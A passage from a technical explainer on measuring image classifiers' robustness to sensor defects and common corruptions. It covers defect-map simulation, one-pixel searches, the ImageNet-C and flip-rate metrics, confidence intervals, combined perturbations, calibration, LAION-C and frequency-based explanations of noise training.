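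Gallon and colleagues' spacecraft-camera simulator generates new defects for each image. It renders a comet as a lander's camera would see it, in pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and can add 10 to 150 broken pixels and one to five black or white lines. Each broken pixel has a random brightness and, to imitate demosaicing, also affects its neighbours. The simulator can also add dust, stray light, blur and dark corners. Gallon and colleagues produced 5,000 pictures with masks marking the faulty areas.

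Gallon and colleagues made the pictures to train programs that detect camera faults, and did not test a classifier. Varied defects suit this purpose, and the pictures are deliberately unrelated to one another. But a detector trained on them can't learn the clearest sign of a permanent defect, which is that it stays in place while the scene moves. They also chose the number of defects to provide enough examples rather than to match the radiation expected on a particular mission, so the pictures don't show how often a lander would have trouble with defects.

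Cavey and colleagues chose new positions "for every experiment" but don't say whether all the images in a trial shared them. If they did, each of the 25 trials simulates a different camera, and the spread between trials is as informative as the average. The following test would match a real camera more closely.

1. Draw one defect map with positions, leakage rates and any dead lines, in numbers that suit the age of the sensor.
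2. Apply it to raw versions of all the test images, and adjust each hot pixel for exposure time and ISO.
3. Correct the defects that the camera would know about, then demosaic, compress, and crop or shrink the pictures as the real system does.
4. Record the accuracy for this map and which images the classifier got wrong.
5. Repeat with the same images and many other maps.

The defect map must stay fixed to the sensor rather than to the crop. As a car approaches a sign, the sign's image moves across the sensor and grows, so a defect may lie on the sign in some frames and beside it in others.

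The report should give the average accuracy, the spread across maps and the results for the worst maps. A test with few maps can easily miss rare harmful ones. If 1% of cameras have a seriously harmful map, a test with 25 maps has a 22% chance of including one. With 100 maps the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Testing more images per map does not improve these odds.

### Random defects and the worst possible pixel

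Some researchers search for the most harmful defect instead of drawing one at random. Cavey and colleagues describe the best-known example, the one-pixel attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai, which changes a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture to make a network misclassify it. The attack uses differential evolution, which starts with many random candidates, each a position and a colour. It combines candidates into new ones, keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, and repeats. The attacker needs to see only the network's output probabilities.

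Szczepankiewicz, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Testing and Verification of the Deep Neural Networks Against Sparse Pixel Defects*, adapted this kind of search to test safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. They argue that a few faulty pixels can disrupt such a system without a human noticing, and that searching for harmful cases helps simulate real problems such as stained or partly hidden objects. Their method outperformed existing attacks and found cases those attacks missed.

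A successful worst-case search proves that a harmful defect exists, but not that wear is likely to produce it. *Medical images under tampering* (2024) blurs this distinction by saying that a one-pixel attack "could occur by accident or an equipment malfunction". A malfunction can change one pixel, but the search doesn't measure how likely that change is to cause a misclassification.

Tajak, Nurzyńska and Piórkowski (2025) measured something closer to this probability in *Vulnerability to one-pixel attacks of neural network architectures in medical image classification*. They trained seven networks to classify brain scans into four diagnoses, then counted the positions at which a single bright pixel changed the diagnosis.

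| Network | Vulnerable positions, 96 by 96 | Vulnerable positions, 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 20 (0.22%) | 50 (0.10%) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39 (0.42%) | 38 (0.07%) |
| VGG-16 | 79 (0.85%) | 99 (0.20%) |
| NASNetMobile | 120 (1.30%) | not tested |

The percentages are the chance that one bright pixel at a random position changes the diagnosis. For MobileNetV2 on the smaller scans, that is about one in 450, or an average of 20 vulnerable pixels per scan. An attacker who can choose the position needs only one. If every scan had about 20, an attacker could change every diagnosis. If instead 5% of the scans had all the vulnerable pixels, about 400 each, an attacker would fail on the other 95%. Either way, a random defect would change about one diagnosis in 450 overall, but in the second case it would change about one in 23 among the vulnerable scans. A tester therefore needs to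 know how the vulnerable pixels are distributed across scans, as well as the average.

The percentage of vulnerable pixel positions for EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 was lower on the larger scans, mostly because those scans have 5.4 times as many pixels. EfficientNet-B0 had almost the same number of vulnerable positions at both sizes, and MobileNetV2 had more than twice as many on the larger scans. Tajak and colleagues conclude that higher resolution made both models more robust, but while it made a random change less likely to hit a vulnerable position, it did not clearly make an attacker's task harder. These figures also don't estimate failure rates for ageing equipment, because an MRI scanner computes its pictures from radio signals and has no light sensor that could develop hot pixels.

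Random tests, by contrast, can miss rare harmful maps. If 300 random maps cause no serious loss of accuracy, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of cameras would have such a loss, provided the simulated maps resemble real ones. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, almost 1,000 cameras could still be affected. The tester can then search for harmful maps that the random sample missed and estimate how often wear would produce each one. Harmful maps may still exist even if the search finds none.

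A search for realistic defects should also alter the raw image, then pass it through the rest of the camera chain. A one-pixel attack usually changes a pixel of the classifier's input, after any resizing. If the software has averaged a picture down from 1,920 to 224 pixels across, turning one input pixel fully white would require about 73 neighbouring sensor pixels to saturate together, which scattered radiation damage is very unlikely to cause. This limit doesn't apply to a small crop at full resolution, where a single hot pixel can change several input pixels at once.

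## How a sweep is turned into scores

A sweep gives one accuracy for each perturbation at each strength, so a thorough test can produce dozens or hundreds of numbers per classifier. To rank classifiers, researchers condense these into one or two scores. The best-known method comes with the ImageNet-C benchmark.

### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruptions in four groups.

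| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The sweep applies each of the 15 corruptions at five severities to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 75 altered copies of the test set, or 3.75 million images.

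Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test how classifiers cope with corruptions they have not seen before, so they discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do so anyway to say so clearly. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

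Training can follow this rule and still include corruptions very similar to those in the test. Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur, and Laugros and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise makes a classifier more robust to others.

ImageNet-C has no test for dead pixels or a dead column. Impulse noise comes closest, but it changes at least 3% of the colour values, in different places in each image. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore no evidence of how well a classifier handles images from a camera with a failed column. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) combines four of the original corruptions with six sensor and transmission faults, including random dead pixels at rates from 1% to 22%. Even the lowest rate would mean about 20,000 dead pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 sensor.

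The severity levels for the new faults in that test were set with measures of image similarity before any classifier was run, so they couldn't be chosen to suit the results. Level 5 of the new faults was still often harsher than level 5 of the old ones. Severity levels rank strengths only within one corruption, so severity 3 fog need not be as hard as severity 3 noise.

Other versions, such as CIFAR-10-C, use small pictures. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on 32×32-pixel pictures don't predict robustness on larger ones.

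### Corruption error, with and without the clean error

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$ of corruption $c$. The corruption error divides the classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

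A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on everything, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Here is an invented example with two corruptions. All entries are error rates in percent.

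| Classifier and corruption | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, noise | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| New, noise | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 280 |
| Baseline, blur | 40 | 44 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 56 | 250 |
| New, blur | 20 | 24 | 28 | 35 | 42 | 46 | 175 |

The new classifier's corruption error is $280/350=80\%$ for noise and $175/250=70\%$ for blur, so its mCE is 75%. For the relative version, the tester subtracts five times each classifier's clean error from its sums. This gives $(280-100)/(350-200)=120\%$ for noise and $(175-100)/(250-200)=150\%$ for blur, an average of 135%. The new classifier makes fewer errors than the baseline in every column, but its error rises more when the images are corrupted.

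The original results from 2019 show the same split. Clean error was 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% was much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0% was slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks and that most of the gain in mCE came from better clean accuracy.

That conclusion depends on counting lost points. Their published figures imply that AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on clean pictures to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. AlexNet lost about 35 points and ResNet-50 about 37, but AlexNet kept only 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 51%. The relative measure counts lost points, so it favours a weak classifier, which has fewer to lose. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust when measured by the share of accuracy kept,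 as Laugros and colleagues did.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weight. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under brightness, so one point of improvement on brightness lowers the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. In the relative version, the factor is nearly four, because brightness added only 13 points to AlexNet's error. Readers can undo this weighting if a report also gives the raw accuracies.

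### Flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure prediction stability. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which the picture slowly tilts, brightens, slides sideways or changes in some other mild way. There are ten such perturbations. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes:

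$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of sequences, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and $k_i$ is the number of times the answer changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$. Suppose a classifier gives these answers for two invented sequences of five frames:

| Sequence | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog |
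| Second | bus | bus | bus | truck | bus |

The answer changes once in the first sequence and twice in the second, so the flip probability is $3/8=37.5\%$. In noise sequences, each noisy frame comes directly from the clean picture and not from the frame before it, so the tester compares every frame with the first. Here that gives four differences out of eight, or 50%.

A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When pictures gradually changed in size, ResNet-18 changed its answer in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames and AlexNet in 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate was 66%. Networks can rank differently on stability and corruption robustness. For example, VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

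### What an average hides

The two invented classifiers below have the same average accuracy.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 78% | 75% | 40% | 7% | 56% |
| Classifier B | 68% | 62% | 56% | 50% | 44% | 56% |

Classifier A works well up to severity 3, then its accuracy drops sharply, while B's declines steadily. If the job requires 60% accuracy, A meets the requirement up to severity 3 and B only up to severity 2. If 45% is enough, A still meets it only up to severity 3, but B does so up to severity 4. Which classifier is better depends on the accuracy required and how degraded the images are likely to be.

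Real classifiers have such turning points too. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. This is reasonable, but an average over four severities isn't comparable with an average over five.

Averaging over corruptions hides just as much. The 2019 figures imply that ResNet-50 classified about 68% of pictures correctly under the brightness corruption but only 23% under impulse noise. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) avoid this by plotting the median, quartiles and extremes over 16 corruptions at each severity, so the worst result stays visible.

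An average can also hide a weak category. If a classifier gets 87% of the pictures right in nine equally common categories and 17% in the tenth, its average is 80%. Identifying a weak category in ImageNet-C takes care, because each category has only 50 validation images. Even if a classifier's true accuracy were 75% in all 1,000 categories, the worst one would typically score about 54% by chance. A tester who suspects a weak category should therefore check it on new pictures.

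### The margin of error

If a classifier gets a share $r$ of $N$ test images right, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$r\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

| Test images | Margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.85 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.38 points |

The interval covers only the luck of which images are in the test. It doesn't cover a simulation that differs from the real camera.

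Suppose classifier A gets 75% of 10,000 images right and classifier B gets 76%. If each had its own 10,000 images, the margin on the difference would be ±1.2 points, so the one-point lead could be luck. But both usually see the same images, and the tester can compare them image by image. Say that only B is right on 350 images and only A is right on 250. All other images tell the tester nothing about which is better. The lead is $(350-250)/10{,}000$, or 1 point, and its margin is about

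$$1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{350+250}}{10{,}000}\approx0.48\ \text{points}$$

so B is very probably better under these conditions. The tester can only do this calculation with the result for every image, which is a good reason to publish more than the totals.

The same images also recur at every severity. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that ImageNet-C reuses the clean validation images. Five severities of 10,000 images give 50,000 results, but treating them as 50,000 separate images would give a margin of ±0.38 points, which is too small. If each image were either classified correctly at all five severities or misclassified at all five, the extra results would add no information and the margin would stay at ±0.85 points, the same as for 10,000 images. The real margin is between these two values.

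The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a score from the test results themselves. The tester draws 10,000 images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, keeps all the results for each drawn image together, and recalculates the score. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of scores.

Images used for tuning can also leak into the test set as corrupted copies. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) adjusted their classifiers on 20% of the clean validation images, then removed the corrupted copies of those images from ImageNet-C before testing.

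Random perturbations add uncertainty to the score, since an image classified correctly under one draw of noise may be misclassified under the next. Suppose a model always classifies half of 10,000 images correctly and gets the other half right half the time, so its expected accuracy is 75%. One draw per image gives a margin of error of ±0.85 percentage points. Five draws per image reduce it to ±0.58, but no number of draws brings it below ±0.49, because the score still depends on which images were chosen. When all images share one random pattern, such as a camera's defect map, the tester needs many patterns instead.

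### Several perturbations at once

A street picture taken at night may be dark, noisy and blurred together, but ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. Testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. Three perturbations that can each be absent or at one of five severities have $6^3=216$ combinations:

- 1 with no perturbation
- 15 with one
- 75 with two
- 125 with all three

If order matters, as it does for blur and noise, there are 916 combinations. All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions would have about 470 billion, even ignoring order.

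Six corruptions at one strength each can form 1,950 ordered combinations of two or more, so testers use only a sample. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) uses all 30 ordered pairs and 130 of the larger combinations. The classifiers train only on single corruptions, so the test measures whether they can handle combinations of corruptions they learned separately.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) tested pairs of perturbations on CIFAR-10, combining salt-and-pepper noise with Gaussian noise or with rotation, in both orders. They used 69 test sets of 500 images each. Three networks trained on clean images scored between 91% and 95% on the clean test set and between 83% and 86% on their worst set. The paper's summary doesn't separate single perturbations from pairs, so it doesn't show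 whether a pair does more damage than expected from the effects of each perturbation alone.

Dai and Berleant also trained the networks on perturbed pictures and concluded that training on pairs of perturbations improves robustness. They based this partly on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the accuracies over the test sets divided by their mean. It fell from an average of 2.94% with clean training to 1.82% with single perturbations and 1.42% with pairs. But a low value only means that the accuracies are similar, and they can all be poor. ResNet-50 had its lowest value, 0.12%, after training on salt-and-pepper noise followed by Gaussian noise. Its best accuracy on any test set was then 82.2%, below the 85.5% that the clean-trained version reached on its worst test set.

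AlexNet's mean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 89.7% with the same pair. Averaged over all three networks, however, accuracy was 88.3% with clean training and 87.4% with pairs. With 500 images, the margin of error on a single accuracy near 88% is about ±2.8 points, so many of the smaller gaps in the study could be due to chance.

### Estimating the combinations without testing them all

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, run the cheap tests and predict the expensive ones. Their program works in four steps:

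1. The user chooses the perturbations and severities that suit the application.
2. The program runs every test with one or two perturbations.
3. It trains a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees, to predict from the severities whether the classifier will get a picture right.
4. The user asks for the accuracy in some region, such as "zoom above 2, or brightness at 5 with blur at 1".

With three perturbations, the program runs 91 of the 216 tests, including the clean one, and predicts the other 125. It can also stop a test early once successive batches of 100 pictures give nearly the same accuracy. This saves time but makes the estimate less precise. A test that stopped after 300 pictures at 75% accuracy would have a margin of error of ±4.9 points.

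If perturbations acted independently, multiplying their separate accuracies would give their combined accuracy, and no forest would be needed. Arif and colleagues give the example of one perturbation that leaves 90% accuracy and another that leaves 80%, which together should leave $0.9\times0.8=72\%$. This formula works only if the classifier makes no errors on clean pictures. Suppose its clean accuracy is 90% and two perturbations do no harm. The product is 81%, although the accuracy is still 90%. Dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy, then multiplying the product of these ratios by the clean accuracy, corrects this. The corrected estimate is still too low if the same difficult pictures fail under both perturbations.

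To check the forest, Arif and colleagues ran all 216 tests on five tasks: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, objects in driving scenes, German traffic signs and pairs of written questions. On CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, every prediction was within 5 points of the measured accuracy. Across all five tasks, more than 90% were within 10 points.

That last figure includes the tests the forest had trained on, where large errors are unlikely. If all the errors of more than 10 points fell among the 125 new combinations, they could affect up to 17% of those. The paper gives an overall error below 7%, but in the region where all three perturbations were at severity 3 or higher, the error in the average accuracy reached 10.9 points on one task.

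A random forest predicts accuracy by averaging results from the tests it was trained on, so its prediction can never be lower than the worst one- or two-perturbation result. If three strong perturbations together reduce accuracy below that, the forest will overestimate it. Arif and colleagues found that adding a few three-perturbation tests improves predictions for four perturbations, and they recommend doing so when users suspect such effects.

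Complete testing of 10,000 pictures takes 2.16 million classifications. The program runs 58% fewer without early stopping, and early stopping increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks. Starting with one and two perturbations also gave better predictions than running the same number of tests on random combinations. The method is therefore a good way to find regions to test fully, but regions that matter for safety still need measured results.

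### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A classifier that becomes less certain as its pictures get worse can hand difficult cases to a person. Researchers call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

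$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its ECE is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0=0.06$.

Ovadia and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 16 corruptions at five severities and found that calibration generally got worse along with accuracy. They also tried several remedies. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number that the tester tunes on clean pictures. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages its answers over many runs. An ensemble averages the answers of separately trained networks, here ten. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 80 combinations of corruption and severity.

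| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted pictures but much less well on heavily corrupted ones. A temperature tuned on clean pictures corrects the overconfidence found there, but heavier corruption needs a larger correction.

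Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that calibration on ImageNet-C declined more slowly for two newer designs without convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, than for older networks. Larger models were usually slightly worse calibrated on clean pictures but better on corrupted ones.

Such rankings depend partly on the measure. When bins hold few answers, chance differences between accuracy and confidence raise the ECE, and Minderer and colleagues show that they raise it less for more accurate models. In one comparison, changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between accuracy and calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) varied the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet pictures from −50% to +50%. A vision transformer scored better than a ResNet at every brightness on one calibration measure, but on another measure the ranking of the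 two models changed within that range.

Results from synthetic corruptions may not carry over to other kinds of distribution shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner, for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Ensembles also improved calibration under these shifts, and classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on pictures like those in the training data.

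Accuracy can also stay level or rise while the answers become less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about corrupted pictures. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because the models happened to correct some wrong answers, even as their support for answers that had been right weakened. If a model's probability for the correct option falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other option exceeds 0.3, its accuracy doesn't change, but slightly more corruption could change its answer. Sui and colleagues chose 849 questions on which corruption changes answers, so their results show how such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

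A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a classifier that always reports 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Testers can check for this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

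In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 food pictures with four possible answers each. Ferdous compared two measures of confidence: the percentage the model wrote when asked how sure it was, and the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer. When Ferdous darkened the pictures to 15% of their brightness and added noise, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The written confidence fell by 3 points, to 87%, and the average probability fell by 6 points. The AUROC of the average probability was 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5, the chance level.

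Under milder damage, the internal probability separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC usually above 0.9, while the written percentage was often close to chance. This evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest, because several of the clearest differences come from conditions with 99% accuracy on 100 pictures, where there is only one wrong answer. The evidence for the failure in the dark is much stronger because it includes 78 wrong answers. A second small model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 97% to 42%. Ferdous recommends checking picture quality before the picture reaches the model, because a confidence threshold would let most of these errors through.

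## Which models and training methods hold up

The best image classifiers now lose far less accuracy to blur and noise than the networks of 2019 did. In *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2 had the best ImageNet-C robustness of all the models compared. Ordinary networks have improved too. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 76.7% for a ResNet-50 with standard training and 66.5% with a modern training recipe. ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, reaches 53.6% with such a recipe.

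A model with a good average score can still fail severely on some pictures, as Ferdous found with a small multimodal model that was guessing on dark, noisy pictures of food. A good average also doesn't show why a model does well. The model may recognise objects under almost any damage, or it may just have trained on many blurred and noisy pictures. The difference matters when a camera develops a fault that was absent from the training pictures. The main question about any training method is therefore whether its gains transfer to kinds of damage not used in training.

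### Distortions that web pictures rarely contain

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar pictures. It did so when models trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but many now train on huge collections from the web, such as LAION. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions, they easily found similar pictures. They also built six distortions that should be rare on the web:

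- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small picture of similar colour.
- **Glitch** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 patches from other pictures.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

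The FID, a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ, was about 70 between LAION and the new test set and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The new distortions are therefore less familiar than ImageNet-C's, though the FID can't rule out that some models have seen similar ones.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal models and 19 people on 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severity levels.

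| Distortion | EVA-G, the best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitch | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
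| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Average of all six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The two multimodal models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" score of 55.2% is the average of the six best scores rather than one person's result. EVA-G still scores 12 points higher.

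That lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. At the highest severity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models then rely on the background. A model can be marked correct for answering "boat" based on the water between the stickers, without recognising the boat. Li and colleagues also chose the highest severities so that either people or one particular vision transformer could only guess, which affects the comparison between people and models.

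The models and the people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts. For example, two observers who are each right half the time would agree on 50% of the pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.4$. Kappa between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. A tester therefore can't rely on human errors to predict which pictures a model will get wrong, even if both have the same accuracy.

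Some of the models' success may also come from training that resembles the tests. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of a picture, which is similar to recognizing a picture partly covered by stickers or shapes. But practice with one kind of covering evidently doesn't guarantee success with another, since BEiT-v2, which learns in a similar way, scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes.

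Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. The distorted pictures must therefore have kept enough information to identify most of the objects.

LAION-C and ImageNet-C also rank models differently. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order between the two tests. For an engineer whose camera produces blur and noise, ImageNet-C's corruptions are still more relevant, even if the model learned to handle them from web pictures. LAION-C is more informative about damage that nobody anticipated, although its corruptions include mosaics of other photographs, which no camera fault resembles.

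### Why training with noise makes fog harder

The simplest way to prepare a network for noise is to add noise to its training pictures. Ford and colleagues noticed that this improves performance on noise and many kinds of blur but makes it worse on fog and low contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern by the frequencies that each corruption changes.

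Most of the contrast in a natural photograph is in coarse patterns (low frequencies), such as a dark animal against a bright field. Fine detail (high frequencies) is much weaker. Gaussian noise adds equal amounts at every frequency, so it obscures fine detail first. Blur removes fine detail. Lowering the contrast weakens every pattern by the same factor, so most of the change is in the coarse patterns. Fog also acts mainly on coarse patterns.

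A network trained with noise learns to ignore fine detail, because the noise makes that detail unreliable. It should therefore be more accurate on noisy images, and on blurred ones too, since it doesn't rely on the detail that blur removes. But it depends more on coarse patterns, so fog and low contrast should reduce its accuracy more.

Yin and colleagues tested this with several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained one with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.4 from image to image. Another had a filter in front that removed fine detail, which tests the explanation more directly because it involves no noise. They trained a third with AutoAugment, a mixture of image alterations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast alterations because these overlap with the test. The table gives accuracy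 averaged over five severities.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Noise training | Fine detail removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 54.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 56.6% |
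| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 65.3% |

In every row, the filter changed accuracy as predicted, raising it on noise and blur and lowering it on contrast and fog. A filter that removed the coarsest patterns instead had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 64.6% on fog and 49.1% on contrast but lowering it to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy images by almost 25 points but helped much less on blurred ones. On CIFAR-10 it slightly lowered accuracy on defocus blur, from 84.6% to 83.7%, and on motion blur, from 80.8% to 77.2%. The frequency explanation predicts the direction of the larger effects better than the size of the smaller ones.

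An average can hide this trade-off or exaggerate it. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 77% to 83%, but Yin and colleagues' mean corruption error (mCE), which measures errors relative to the ordinary network's, fell only from 100% to 98%. Errors in fog rose from 10% to 28%, which enters the mCE as a near tripling.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues found that sensitivity to frequencies does not fully explain how networks handle fog. If it did, training with noise that matches the strength of fog at each frequency should help. On CIFAR-10, training with this noise instead lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest, although the network became more robust to coarse stripe patterns. The researchers suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse patterns, which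 carry most of the picture. The noise also did not reproduce the way fog's patterns fit together into a pale haze.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and architecture, so a tester can't assume that a new model has the same weak frequencies as ResNet-50. Krishnamachari and colleagues also improved accuracy on robustness tests by changing these sensitivities during training, which suggests that the sensitivities affect robustness. However, according to *Suppress and Diversify*, a large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper found that several explanations based on a single bias in what networks use don't hold.

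### AugMix and other mixtures

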